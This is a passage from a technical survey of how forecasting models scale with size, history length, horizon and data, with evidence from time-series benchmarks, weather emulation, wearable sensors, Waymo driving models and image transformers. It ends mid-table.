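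Pruning removed most of the larger models' disadvantage but did not make accuracy improve with size. After pruning, the Small, Base and Large text-based models trained on single files had MAEs of 0.283, 0.293 and 0.283. The number-trained models had MAEs of 0.287, 0.284 and 0.290. Overfitting could produce the same result, since removing layers leaves fewer parameters to fit noise.

A comparison with random pruning gives some support to both interpretations. With all of GPT-2's layers, OneFitsAll had an average MSE of 0.348 on five datasets. Keeping a random selection of layers lowered it slightly, to 0.343, and keeping the same number of high-scoring layers lowered it further, to 0.329. In CALF, though, random pruning raised the error.

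The deleted layers had contributed to OneFitsAll's predictions. After pruning, the model's MSE on ETTh1 was 0.627 without fine-tuning and 0.429 with it. The rest of the network had adapted to those layers but could learn to work without them.

A more basic objection, which Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, is that language models also have many redundant layers but still improve with size. Redundancy alone therefore can't explain why some forecasters don't improve with size. In *Less is More*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues found redundancy in pretrained forecasters too, so it isn't limited to networks trained on one small file.

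Idle layers may result from the other two problems. Blake and colleagues note that parts of a wide network can stop learning under standard settings. A small dataset may also contain too few patterns to require 28 layers.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Billion-parameter models probably do badly on single public files mainly because the data is scarce. For larger collections, tuning remains a plausible explanation. Toto 2.0 can't settle the question because it differs from the failed sweeps in tuning method, amount of data and data mix.

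A better experiment would train one design at four or more sizes and vary tuning and data separately. Half the models would share one learning rate, and the other half would use u-μP or a rate tuned for each size. Each half would train once on the 41 datasets of Qiu and colleagues and once on a larger collection, such as the 230 billion points that accompany GIFT-Eval. That collection would give a 1.73-billion-parameter model about 130 points per parameter. All the models would forecast the same unfamiliar series.

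If tuning is the obstacle, the retuned models should improve with size even on the 41 datasets. If data is the obstacle, larger models should do better on the larger collection even with a shared learning rate. If larger models do better only when both change, both are obstacles.

Further runs could separate the effect of data variety from that of quantity by varying the number of sources while keeping the number of data points fixed. *Corpus Composition Matters* reports part of such a test, in which forecasters were trained on several mixtures of real and synthetic data, but with only one size of each model.

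The results would be easier to interpret with measurements of training error and of how much each layer changes its input. A large model that has lower training error than a small one but forecasts worse is overfitting, while one that has higher training error as well has a training problem. If the middle layers change their input more once the data or tuning improves, then poor data or tuning was keeping them from contributing. If they still change it very little while forecast error keeps falling with model size, redundant layers are as harmless in forecasters as they seem to be in language models.

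## How history length, horizon and noise limit the gain from size

Even with good tuning and plentiful data, a larger model may not forecast better. The history may be too short to show how the series behaves, or the future may depend on events that past values don't reflect. Some researchers therefore expect size to help only under certain conditions, and try to measure how the gain changes with history length, horizon and noise.

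### When a longer history hurts

A longer history might seem harmless, since a model could ignore the extra values. But a model has to learn which values to ignore, and it has only limited data to learn from. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting*, worked out the consequences. They describe a history by the number of independent features it contains, d, which grows with its length. They picture the model as dividing all possible histories into M regions and fitting a simple linear rule in each, so M stands for model size. D is the amount of training data. When data is fairly plentiful, and leaving out constants, their formula is

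error = noise + 1/d^(k−1) + d²/M^(4/d) + M·d/D

- The noise term is the irreducible error.
- The term 1/d^(k−1) is the cost of cutting off older values, and it shrinks as the history gets longer. The number k measures how quickly the features lose importance.
- The term d²/M^(4/d) is the cost of a model that is too coarse. More features spread the same number of regions more thinly, so this cost rises with d and falls with M.
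- The term M·d/D is the cost of fitting noise in the training data. Each region has about D/M examples from which to estimate d quantities.

Lengthening the history reduces one of these sources of error and increases two others, so there is a best length. More training data increases that length. Once fitting noise is the main problem, a larger model does best with a shorter history. In all of Shi and colleagues' experiments, k was below 2, which implies that ten times as much data would more than triple the best d, and making M ten times larger would divide it by the same factor.

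When data is scarce, the theory treats a large model as one that finds the most similar training example and copies what followed, so making the model larger does not change the error. Longer histories make data scarce sooner because overlapping stretches of a series are nearly the same example, so a dataset contains fewer independent examples as each one gets longer.

The team tested the theory on eight public datasets, including ETT, Traffic and Weather, forecasting 192 steps ahead each time. The best history length grew with the amount of training data, as predicted. It also differed greatly between datasets. A linear model did best with fewer than 30 steps of history on daily exchange rates but more than 300 on ETTh1, even though it had over six times as much exchange-rate data to learn from. In exchange rates, a few features carry most of the variation, so a longer history adds mostly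 noise.

Error usually fell toward a floor as models got wider. The exception was ModernTCN, a convolutional network, which overfitted the ETTm1 dataset when it was too wide. Where widening ModernTCN stopped helping, the wider versions did best with shorter histories. For a simple network that was still improving with size, the best history length hardly changed.

A sweep that gives every size the same long history may therefore put the largest models at a disadvantage when data is limited. This could explain some of the rise in error that Qiu and colleagues found on single files, where every model received 336 steps. Shi and colleagues recommend comparing models at their own best lengths, but that alone would mix the effects of size and history length, so the safest design tests every size at several lengths.

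The theory rests on strong simplifying assumptions, and Shi and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same small dataset. They leave open whether the theory applies to foundation models.

### Why a pretrained model needs a long history

A foundation model has to work out how an unfamiliar series behaves before it can forecast it. Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2026) show in *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?* that this can take far more history than the number of past steps on which the series' next value depends.

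Suppose each value is the previous value times a fixed multiplier, plus random noise with a variance of 4. A model that knows the multiplier needs only the latest value to forecast the next one. If a model doesn't know the multiplier, sees only the latest value, 10, and considers multipliers of 0.8 and 0.2 equally likely, it should expect the next value to be near 8 or near 2. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is then 5. This is 3 away from both, so not knowing the multiplier adds 9 to the 4 from noise, for an expected squared error of 13. With a long history, the model can learn the multiplier and bring the error down to 4.

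With one past value, no model of any size can get its error below 13. The lowest error a model can reach therefore depends on its input as well as on the series. More generally, Butera and colleagues prove that if each value depends on the previous P values, and those P values don't identify the process that produced them, even the best possible model needs a history longer than P to reach the minimum error.

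They also generated 1,000 series in which each value depended on the previous two. A small network trained separately on each series came close to the minimum error with a history of two steps. One network shared by all the series needed a much longer history.

To test whether released models behave the same way, the team gave Moirai 2.0 and Timer-XL the latest 24 values and an older stretch that ended two weeks earlier. On most of the four real datasets, lengthening the older stretch lowered the error much as lengthening an ordinary history did. Values that old probably have little direct influence on the next day, so they seem to help mainly by letting the model identify what kind of series it is forecasting.

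Training a model on the series can partly make up for a short history. Dai and colleagues measured the error of TimesFM 2.5 relative to the seasonal naive forecast. Without fine-tuning, the relative error was 1.04 with 96 past steps and 0.80 with 512. After they fine-tuned the model on each task, the errors were 0.83 and 0.75, so the gap between the short and long histories shrank by about two thirds.

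### A formula for size, history and horizon

Dai and colleagues combined these effects in a formula they call the Unified Scaling Law. They fitted it to their tests of 21 released models, which covered histories of 128 to 8,192 steps and horizons of up to 720. In the formula, R is the model's error divided by that of the seasonal naive forecast, N is the number of active parameters in millions, L is the history length and H is the horizon. All logarithms are natural.

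They began with three slopes, each of which describes how log R changes when one quantity grows and the others stay fixed:

- For log N, the slope is −0.00185 log L. Larger models do better, and more so with a long history.
- For log L, it is −0.362 − 0.00185 log N + 0.0444 log L. A longer history helps, but by less and less.
- For log H, it is 0.0429. The advantage over the seasonal naive forecast shrinks as the horizon grows.

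Only one kind of formula has all three slopes, and integrating them gives

log R = 0.966 + 0.0429 log H − 0.362 log L − 0.00185 log N log L + 0.0222 (log L)²

The number 0.00185 appears in two of the slopes because of the term that multiplies log N by log L. The squared term's coefficient is half the one in its slope, because differentiating a square doubles its coefficient. The constant 0.966 sets the overall level of error.

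For a model with 100 million parameters, a history of 1,024 steps and a horizon of 96, the logarithms are 4.605, 6.931 and 4.564, and the terms add up to 0.966 + 0.196 − 2.510 − 0.059 + 1.067 = −0.340. R is then e^−0.340, or 0.71, so the formula predicts an error 29% below that of the seasonal naive forecast. The table gives R for other cases with the same horizon.

| History length | 10 million parameters | 100 million | 1 billion |
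|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.911 | 0.892 | 0.874 |
| 1,024 | 0.733 | 0.712 | 0.691 |
| 4,096 | 0.705 | 0.681 | 0.657 |
| 8,192 | 0.715 | 0.688 | 0.662 |

Multiplying the parameters by ten cuts the error by 2.0% with 128 past steps, 2.9% with 1,024 and 3.5% with 4,096. Going from 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters, the range of model sizes in Toto 2.0, cuts it by about 9% with 4,096 steps. Lengthening a short history helps much more. Going from 128 steps to 1,024 cuts the 100-million-parameter model's error by 20%, and a 10-million-parameter model with 1,024 steps does far better than a billion-parameter model with 128. If a forecaster receives only a short stretch of a long record, it makes sense to give it more of that record before trying a larger model.

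More history stops helping when its slope reaches zero, at about 3,800 steps for a model with 10 million parameters and 4,600 for one with a billion. Dai and colleagues checked this on eight models and 12 tasks that had full histories at every length. Doubling the history from 1,024 to 2,048 steps lowered the error by 3.5% on average, and doubling it again to 4,096 lowered it by 1.3%. Extending it further raised the error slightly.

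In this formula, larger models benefit from slightly longer histories, whereas Shi and colleagues found that larger models can do better with shorter ones. Both can be right, because the models were trained differently. Shi's models had to learn everything from one file, where a longer history gives more chances to fit noise. Pretrained models have already learned from a large collection and use the history to identify the new series.

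Dai and colleagues explain why model size and history length might reinforce each other. If a series follows a rule with many parts, a larger model may be able to represent more of them, but it still has to estimate each one from the history. When the history is short, those estimates are too poor for the extra capacity to help much.

### How far the formula can be trusted

When the team left the Toto 2.0 models out of the fit, the formula's predictions of those models' average error over five horizons were off by only 1.09% or 1.50%, depending on the history length. Its predictions for the 150 individual points were off by 11.53%.

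The small prediction errors on the averages are only modest support for the size term, because Toto's own errors don't vary much with size. If the five models followed the formula exactly, the best-fitting flat line, which assumes size has no effect, would miss them by only about 3%. The prediction is more accurate than that, and the flat line's level could be chosen only after seeing the results.

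The size term makes almost no difference to how well the formula predicts individual points. Dai and colleagues fitted a version without it, which missed the Toto points by 11.84%, compared with 11.53% for the full formula. On all 1,070 points from their own experiments, the version without size did slightly better, at 9.96% against 10.13%. Neither difference is clearly distinguishable from chance. Most of the variation in error evidently comes from history length, horizon and the particular model.

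The size coefficient is uncertain too. Across repeated resamples of the datasets, 95% of the estimates fell between 0.0009 and 0.0032. With 4,096 past steps, that means a tenfold larger model cuts the error by between 1.7% and 6%. Resampling the models as well would probably widen the range.

To separate size from design, they measured the effect of size only within each of four model families (Toto 2.0, Moirai 1, Chronos-2 and Chronos-Bolt) and then pooled the slopes. With Toto removed, though, the estimate rests on seven models in three families. The fit also can't confirm that size helps more with a longer history, because a version with an extra term that lets size help regardless of history predicted held-out datasets equally well. The team chose the simpler formula.

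Another weakness is that the formula puts no lower limit on the error that larger models can reach, so every tenfold increase in size brings the same percentage gain. With 4,096 past steps, it predicts a 3.1% fall in error from 313 million to 2.5 billion parameters. Toto's MASE on the full GIFT-Eval benchmark fell by only 1.0% over that range. The formula is a reasonable guide to the average gain from size among released models, which is a few percent for each tenfold increase. Developers can't rely on it to predict whether enlarging a particular model will help, and it would have been wrong about Moirai 2.0, whose error rose with size.

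### Forecasting far beyond the usual horizon

The formula also assumes that size helps equally at every horizon. This seems adequate up to 720 steps, since versions that let the gain vary with horizon had similar errors on held-out datasets. The assumption may not hold for much longer forecasts.

Datadog tested all five Toto models on artificial waves at horizons of 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 steps. In the published example, the series is the sum of three waves that repeat every 500, 100 and 20 steps. *Toto 2.0* describes the results as follows:

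| Parameters | Behavior of the forecast |
|---|---|
| 4M | Follows short-range patterns, then turns flat or noisy |
| 22M | Holds longer but degrades by 4,096 steps |
| 313M | Stable through 4,096 steps, then loses structure |
| 1B | Keeps the pattern at all three horizons |
| 2.5B | Keeps it more accurately |

Size helps much more clearly here than in Toto's results on standard benchmarks. One likely reason is that small errors add up. The fastest wave repeats about 410 times over 8,192 steps, so an error of 0.1% in its period puts the forecast almost half a cycle out by the end. The models also forecast in blocks and used each block as history for the next, so early errors could spread.

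A smooth, repeating wave is an unusually favorable case, and *Toto 2.0* presents the test as an illustration. More than half of the models' training data was also artificial. Even the largest model lost some of the wave's structure at 8,192 steps, where a properly fitted seasonal model would have continued the pattern cleanly. For a series like this, choosing the right simple method would help more than adding parameters.

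Chaotic series are a harder case because tiny differences at the start grow until two runs look unrelated. This happens in the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of moving air, even though they contain no randomness. *Scaling Law for Large-Scale Pre-Training Using Chaotic Time Series* (2025) measured how many training samples a model needed before its forecasts had a very weak correlation of 0.1 with the true values. The number of samples needed grew exponentially with the horizon. Ten billion were not enough at the longest horizon, and the paper estimates that it would take 100 to 200 billion. It found no similar law for the number of parameters.

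### How much of the error is noise?

Larger models may have little room to improve forecasts of share prices. In *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026) forecast the price of a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. For the next day's price, a random walk with drift, which adds a small recent trend to the latest price, had an average percentage error of 0.79%. TiRex, with 35 million parameters, had 0.80%, and Chronos-2, with 120 million, had 0.82%. Neither model beat this simple rule, so past prices probably contain almost nothing more for a larger model to learn.

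The gap is larger at longer horizons. At 252 trading days, about a year, the errors were 9.74% for the random walk, 8.64% for Chronos-2 and 8.34% for TiRex. This doesn't necessarily mean the models can predict markets. The data contain only about 30 separate test periods of that length, and extending a recent trend for a whole year may be a poor baseline. The prices are also public and go back to 1993, so the models may have trained on them or on related series.

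Electricity demand in Poland was far more predictable. At a horizon of 12 hours, the best foundation models had errors of just under 4%, compared with 14% for ARIMA. Lengthening the history from 120 hours to 624 cut Chronos-2's error from 6.7% to 4.4%. The shorter history covers less than a week, so it doesn't include a full cycle of weekdays and weekend. On second-by-second traffic counts, TimesFM's error fell from 36% to 21% as the history grew from 3 minutes to 21, then rose to 22.5% at 41 minutes.

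It would help to know a series' error floor before training a large model on it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Accuracy Law for Deep Time Series Forecasters*, looked for a way to estimate it. They cut each series into stretches, each covering one history and one horizon, and measured the strength of the fast and slow cycles in each stretch. Their complexity score measures how much these strengths vary from stretch to stretch, so a series that always repeats the same pattern scores low.

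The team then trained five kinds of forecaster separately on each of 940 series, 4,700 models in all, and kept the lowest error for each series. The logarithm of that error rose with complexity, with a correlation of 0.78, so complexity accounts for about 60% of its variation. They use the relationship to identify benchmarks with little room for improvement. On the ETT files, for instance, new models improved on earlier ones by 15% in 2022 but by only 3.5% in 2025.

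However, a better model might have a lower error than the best of these five, so their lowest error can't be taken as the irreducible error. The five models received only 96 past values, and none had been pretrained on other series. Some of the error that looks irreducible may come from the short history, as in the example with the unknown multiplier. The score can also overstate difficulty when a series changes in a regular way. A steadily growing wave has different strengths in every stretch, so it counts as complex even though a short formula predicts it exactly.

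### Simple patterns that current models miss

The clearest way to separate noise from a model's own mistakes is to use series whose best possible forecast is known. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SimpleTimeBench, a set of 28 artificial processes, for this purpose. Some are perfectly predictable, such as straight lines, waves and exponential growth. Others are random, and the best forecast is an average or the latest value, with the correct uncertainty. Each model received 208 steps and forecast the next 48.

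Chronos-2 continued straight lines almost perfectly. But on exponential growth, its error was 37% of the error from repeating the last value, and its forecasts changed only about half as much from step to step as the true series. On a wave whose frequency steadily rises, it did slightly worse than always forecasting the historical average. Toto and Moirai also underestimated exponential growth, and all three models tended to pull their forecasts towards the average.

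The models did worst on leading indicators. The researchers supplied a second series that was an exact copy of the target shifted 48 steps ahead, so its last 48 values were the correct forecast. When the target was a random walk, Chronos-2's error relative to repeating the last value fell only from 1.02 to 0.98. It forecast almost perfectly when the second series was aligned with the target and extended into the future. The model can evidently use a second series but fails to detect the delay between the two.

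A similar problem appeared in real data. Water passing one gauge on the Delaware River reaches another, 100 miles downstream, about 14 hours later. Ghoroghchian and colleagues compared Chronos-2 with an 840-parameter linear model trained on the river data. Adding the upstream gauge's readings cut the linear model's MASE by 24%, from 8.82 to 6.69, and Chronos-2's by 6%, from 7.16 to 6.74. The two ended up about equally accurate, but only because Chronos-2 was more accurate before the readings were added. In a test with NVIDIA's share price, where the second series revealed the future price, the linear model's error fell by 62% and Chronos-2's by 6%.

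Dai and colleagues found a similar shortfall with a single series. They generated pairs of processes that differed only in whether each value tended to keep or reverse the sign of an earlier one. A statistical test given the two options always identified the right one from 1,024 past values, leaving no avoidable error. With 2,048 values, TimesFM 2.5 and Chronos-2 had cut their avoidable error by about 60% when the rule involved the previous value. When it involved the value eight steps back, TimesFM cut it by about half and Chronos-2 by less than a quarter. The models had a harder task because they weren't given the two options, but they still used only part of the information in the history.

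So a flat curve of error against size may mean that larger versions of a design share the same weaknesses, rather than that only noise is left. Fine-tuning can correct some of these weaknesses. Chronos-2's forecasts of exponential series improved by more than 50% on several measures after it was trained on those series alone, which suggests that its design doesn't prevent it from forecasting them well. Training on all 28 processes together brought only small gains. Ghoroghchian and colleagues suspect that the architecture can't learn so many basic patterns at once, though they accept that longer or different training might help. They didn't compare several sizes of one model, so we can't tell from their results whether a larger Chronos-2 would make the same mistakes.

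## Evidence from weather maps, body sensors and driving

A model of any size that receives only a thermometer's past readings can't detect a cold front that is still a few hours away. Models of weather maps, wearable sensors and road traffic receive much more information about what they are predicting. They also learn from measurements instead of text, and researchers in all three fields have trained them at many sizes.

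### Maps of the whole atmosphere

Most weather models are trained on ERA5, a record of the global atmosphere in which a physics-based model has combined scattered observations into complete maps. This process, called reanalysis, makes the data smoother than raw readings. The studies below use the years from 1979 onward, on a grid of 1,440 by 721 points. With 71 variables, such as wind, temperature and humidity at several heights, each map holds about 74 million numbers, 67 times as many as the whole Weather file of readings from one station in Jena.

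The usual task is to predict the map six hours ahead. For a ten-day forecast, the model repeats this step 40 times, using each predicted map as the next input. The air that will reach a town in six hours is already on the map, so a good model can reduce forecast error much more with the map than with the town's own readings alone. Better map forecasts from larger models are therefore weak evidence that a larger model would forecast one station better from its own readings.

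Microsoft's Aurora is the best-known large model of this kind. Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024), in *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, trained it with 113 million, 290 million, 660 million and 1.3 billion parameters on the same mix of data. They compared the sizes after 5,000 hours of GPU time each and found that the loss fell as N^-0.026, or about 6% for a tenfold larger model. The largest model is only 11.5 times the size of the smallest, so 6% is roughly the whole gain they observed. (They name four models but describe the fit as using three.)

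This comparison gave each model the same amount of compute. The larger models take longer to process each map, so they had seen fewer maps by the 5,000-hour mark and still did better. With equal data, their lead would probably have been larger. The 6% helps in choosing a model size for a given amount of compute, but it isn't comparable with the size exponents of the forecasting studies.

Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026) ran the best-controlled sweep in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*. They trained one plain transformer design at 15 sizes, from 0.7 million to 457 million parameters, and lowered the learning rate for the larger ones. For each computing budget, they trained small models for many steps and large models for few, so that every run used the same amount of computation. The error plotted against model size forms a U, because the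 smallest models lack capacity and the largest have had too little training. The bottom of the U gives the best size for that budget.

The lowest MSE fell as the -0.217 power of computation over a thousandfold range. Ten times the computation therefore cut it by 39%, compared with 7% in the general forecasters of Edwards and colleagues. The two studies differ in many ways, but one would expect this contrast if six-hour weather maps contain much less noise than a mixed collection of time series.

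The gain also varied between weather variables, with exponents of about 0.4 for air pressure and the height of pressure levels, 0.24 to 0.25 for wind and temperature, and around 0.2 for moisture. Subramanian's team suspects that predictions of pressure improve fastest because pressure varies smoothly across the map, whereas moisture has a lot of fine structure.

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, retrained five published designs on ERA5, together covering sizes from 0.4 million to 798 million parameters. All five improved with size when the amount of training data was fixed. For one of them, Pangu, extra parameters helped little after training on 15 terabytes of data and helped more after 30, which fits the view that a larger model needs more data before its size is useful.

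Their data exponents range from 0.34 for a design called SFNO to 0.51 for Aurora, so processing ten times as much data cut Aurora's loss by a factor of 3.2. But "data" here means the total processed so far in a training run, including any repeats. These exponents therefore measure how quickly a model learns, not how much a longer historical record would help.

Yu and colleagues recommend spending extra computation on more training data rather than more parameters, and making networks wide instead of deep. Subramanian and colleagues found instead that the best model size should grow somewhat faster than the data, and they slightly preferred deeper networks. Subramanian's team has stronger evidence on how to balance model size and data, because at each computation budget their error clearly fell and then rose as model size increased. For two of Yu's designs, GraphCast and AIFS, error was still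 falling as models shrank to the smallest size tested, so the best size may be smaller than any they trained. Yu's team also used one learning rate for all sizes of a design, and the largest AIFS model was nearly unstable at that rate.

### Where the historical record runs out

Subramanian's team then tested their law on two larger budgets. Their training data, from 1979 to 2016, contains about 333,000 hourly maps, so the larger models had to train on the same maps many times. The fourth column of the table shows the loss predicted by extending the fitted slope from the 115-million-parameter model's loss.

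| Arithmetic operations | Parameters | Passes through the data | Loss expected from the slope | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^19 | 115M | 2 | – | 0.0068 |
| 3 × 10^20 | 385M | 6 | 0.0041 | about 0.005 |
| 2.25 × 10^21 | 1.24B | 14 | 0.0027 | about 0.005 |

Both models missed the expected validation loss, the larger one by a wide margin. Their loss on the training maps came close to the prediction, so they had overfit to those 38 years. Stronger measures against overfitting narrowed the gap between training and validation loss for the largest model, but its validation loss leveled off slightly higher, near 0.006. The team considers the limited data the most likely cause but can't rule out that better tuning would have helped.

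This is one of the clearest cases of a scaling law failing when the data runs out. Weather researchers have only one atmosphere to measure, whereas a monitoring company can get more data by collecting readings from more servers.

Simulations may be a way around this. Bodnar and colleagues trained the main Aurora model on several collections of data. Adding climate simulations to ERA5 lowered the error on almost every group of variables, even though the test data also came from ERA5. The best mix, which included forecasts from physics-based models, cut the error on extreme surface values by up to 35%. But the largest collection, which contained all the others, often did worse than ERA5 alone. Bodnar and colleagues suspect that some of the added data was too coarse, or that the model needed more training steps to benefit from the extra data. Training the 1.24-billion-parameter model on their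 best mix would be a good test of whether more varied data can restore the trend.

### From six hours to ten days

Subramanian and colleagues found that weather models trained with more computation had lower error up to ten days ahead, as well as six hours ahead. The improvement in the longer forecasts began to level off at the largest amounts of computation.

Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang (2026), in *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data*, refitted the scaling law at each forecast horizon up to 240 hours. At six hours, a power law in computation fitted the overall error almost perfectly. As the horizon grew, the exponent moved steadily toward zero, so by the tenth day extra computation reduced the error by a much smaller proportion. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, a slightly more accurate first step improves the forecast less at longer horizons. Some variables, including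 humidity high in the atmosphere and north–south wind near the ground, stopped following a clear power law at long horizons, even at many where the overall error still followed one.

A user who needs sharp weather maps may gain more from a different training loss than from a larger model. A model trained to minimize squared error gets the lowest error by blurring any detail whose position it can't predict, such as the exact edge of a band of moist air. Maps became only gradually sharper as models grew. When, for only the last 5% of training, Subramanian's team switched to a loss that also rewards realistic fine detail, the maps became much sharper at every model size they tried, with little change in average error. Training on four consecutive forecast steps during the same final phase lowered long-range error but made the maps blurrier.

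Changing how much each variable counts in the loss hardly affected the scaling law. With the weights used for GraphCast, the compute exponent went from 0.217 to 0.225.

The team's forecasts of Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in 2019, show how easily one can mistake the effects of short training for those of small model size. Three and five days ahead, only the larger models produced a realistic storm. But two of the small models had stopped training early, and after longer training they no longer showed the visible flaws.

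Design and training can also outweigh size in weather models. A 204-million-parameter model from this sweep roughly matched GraphCast, which has only 37 million parameters but, by the team's estimate, took about 12 times as much computation to train.

None of these sweeps tested models of different sizes against weather station readings. Bodnar and colleagues did check the finished 1.3-billion-parameter Aurora against stations around the world. Aurora forecast wind speed better than GraphCast for the first six days and worse after the seventh. The two models differ in design and data as well as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

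Three teams have now found that error on weather maps falls as models or computing budgets grow, which makes the general trend fairly secure. The slopes have not been replicated, because each team measured something different. All three teams also relied at least partly on the same dataset, ERA5. Kiefer and colleagues reused the design and training method of Subramanian's study, which Kiefer also worked on, so their study is an extension rather than an independent check. In contrast to the general trend, Subramanian and colleagues report that an earlier study by Karlbauer and colleagues (2024) found that performance stalled at small model sizes, though on a coarser grid.

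### Body sensors

Google's Large Sensor Model learns from up to 40 million hours of data collected from 165,090 people who wore a Fitbit Sense 2 or a Pixel Watch 2 (Narayanswamy, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Wearable Foundation Models*). The data contain one value per minute for each of 26 signals, including heart rate, movement, skin temperature and skin conductance. Each example covers five hours, which gives a grid of 26 signals by 300 minutes.

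The researchers trained the model to fill in each grid with 80% of it hidden. They then tested it on people who were not in the training data. Three tests had it fill gaps within a recording, where random patches were missing, every sensor was off for a period, or individual sensors were off. The fourth, the only forecasting test, had it predict the minutes after the recording ended.

Error fell as model size, data and computation grew, but the gains began to level off at roughly 10 million hours of data. Larger models also needed far more data to avoid overfitting, partly because training repeated the same examples many times. Each run processed about 205 million examples, but the main training set of 6.6 million hours contains only 1.3 million examples, so each example appeared about 155 times.

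The gains may have leveled off because the extra hours came from people already in the data. To include as many people as possible, the team took ten five-hour stretches from each person, which gave about 8 million hours. To reach 40 million, they had to add more hours from the same people, some of whom contributed much more than others. The gains faded at about the point where the team ran out of new people. Another 10 million hours from new wearers might therefore help more than the curve would lead us to expect.

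Part of the task is also easier than it sounds. The model can't handle gaps in its input, so the researchers filled real gaps with straight lines before training. Some of the values it had to reconstruct may therefore have been interpolated rather than measured. Nine of the signals describe variation in heart rate over a sliding five-minute window, so neighboring minutes share most of their heartbeats. This overlap makes a hidden minute easy to guess when the minutes on either side are visible, but it helps much less with a forecast hours ahead.

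Users care more about whether a watch can recognize what they are doing. The team tested this by having the model detect exercise and distinguish eight activities, such as swimming, running and weightlifting, using labels that wearers had supplied. They report that scaling improved these results too, so lower reconstruction error went with better performance on a practical task, though recognizing an activity is a different problem from predicting future heart rate.

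The sweep used the same devices and signals throughout, which makes the comparison cleaner but limits how far the results apply. *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* (2026) points out that demonstrations of scaling for wearables have come largely from uniform hardware worn in the same place on the body. It is not yet known whether the trend would hold across brands, or for sensors worn on the chest or finger.

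### Driving

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo study, is the largest sweep in this group and used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The model receives five seconds of history, including the positions of nearby road users, the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights. It then predicts how eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds. Much as a language model selects each word, it selects each small movement from a fixed list, taking everyone's earlier movements into account.

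They trained 84 models of one design, with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, and used the weather study's U-curve method to find the best model size for each of seven computing budgets. The table shows how much model size and training data should grow when the budget grows tenfold.

| Kind of data | Growth in model size | Growth in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Text, according to Kaplan and colleagues | 5.5 times | 1.8 times |
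| Text, according to Hoffmann and colleagues | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| Weather maps (Subramanian's team) | 3.8 times | 2.7 times |
| Driving (Waymo) | 4.3 times | 2.8 times |

The driving figures come from exponents of 0.63 (± 0.08) for size and 0.44 (± 0.06) for data. They fall between the two rules for text and are close to those for weather maps. But Waymo's team used the same peak learning rate for all 84 models, and if that rate suited the smallest or largest models poorly, the balance between size and data could shift.

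The absolute model sizes differ much more from those for text. At the same computing budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and trained on correspondingly more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a great many examples to learn rare maneuvers. They also think that driving depends less on stored knowledge than language does. They tested neither idea. Small models are convenient in a car because predictions have to be fast.

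The loss fell as a power of computation, but the curve flattened, and a formula with a constant floor fitted much better. The floor may reflect real unpredictability in how people drive, but it may also come from the data. Each example lasts 16 seconds and starts only 1.5 seconds after the previous one, so neighboring examples share about 90% of their content, and the 541 million examples contain much less variety than the same number of non-overlapping ones would. The model also receives only a simplified description of the scene, without the camera images.

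Models with lower loss also made more accurate predictions. The team had each model generate 64 possible paths for every road user, grouped them into 12, and measured how far the closest one was from the path the road user took. This distance fell as computation increased. The team cautions that the compute budgets cover too narrow a range to establish a power law for this distance, and a curved line fitted the results better than a straight one.

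Driving is a harder test than matching recorded paths, because a planner's own actions change what it sees next and small mistakes can build up. The researchers briefly retrained each model to drive a single car along a given route, then ran it in 30-second simulations among recorded and simulated road users. They counted a run as a failure if the car collided or travelled much more or less far than the human driver had. The number of failures fell as the computation used in the original training grew, again toward a floor.

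This is encouraging, because earlier studies had often found that models that predicted better did not drive better. Those studies compared different designs, whereas Waymo changed only the scale. But the failure count combines collisions with driving that is too bold or too timid, so it could fall without any drop in collisions. Waymo also adjusted each model's assertiveness on the same scenarios it used for the final count, and all the results come from simulation.

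Generating more paths per prediction, between 8 and 1,024, made smaller models competitive with larger ones up to a point. Beyond that point, a larger model was a better use of the same computation.

Waymo's team also tested whether a model can learn to drive from the observed driving of others. They trained models without the paths of Waymo's own cars and tested them on those cars. The models still improved with scale, and ten miles of observed driving improved them as much as two to three miles of demonstrations. Waymo's own cars had recorded all of this data. If the result also holds for data recorded by other vehicles, developers could enlarge their datasets cheaply.

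Smaller studies give partial support. According to Baniodeh and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used 30,000 hours of driving and found a power law in the amount of data for both prediction and simulation, and Huang and colleagues (2024) saw gains from scale with a very similar model and much less computation. In a 2025 study led by Yao, the largest models overfitted. None of these teams tested the balance between model size and data at close to Waymo's scale, so the result on that balance, and the finding that the best models are so small, still rest on one company's data.

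## Evidence from images, proteins, genomes and user behaviour

Researchers have also trained transformers of many sizes on images, proteins, DNA and records of what people click on. The results are only indirect evidence about forecasting, but they test how widely the scaling law holds. The protein studies also show that a model can keep improving at its training task while getting worse at the task people use it for.

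### One transformer for images, video and mathematics

In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether the scaling law for text held for other data. They trained one kind of transformer, with between about 10,000 and a billion parameters, on web images, video, pairs of images and captions, and computer-generated mathematics problems. The models received each image as a sequence of color values, row by row, and predicted each value from the ones before it. An image of 8 by 8 pixels becomes 192 values, three for each pixel. For video, the team first compressed each frame into 256 codes and gave the model 16 frames in a row.

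In every domain, the loss fell as a power of model size toward a constant floor. The last two columns of the table show the effect of growing a model from 100 million to a billion parameters, calculated from the fitted formulas. The mathematics row covers problems harder than those in training.

| Data | Scaling exponent | Fitted floor | Fall in loss above the floor | Fall in total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
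| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.24 | 3.12 | 42% | 0.5% |
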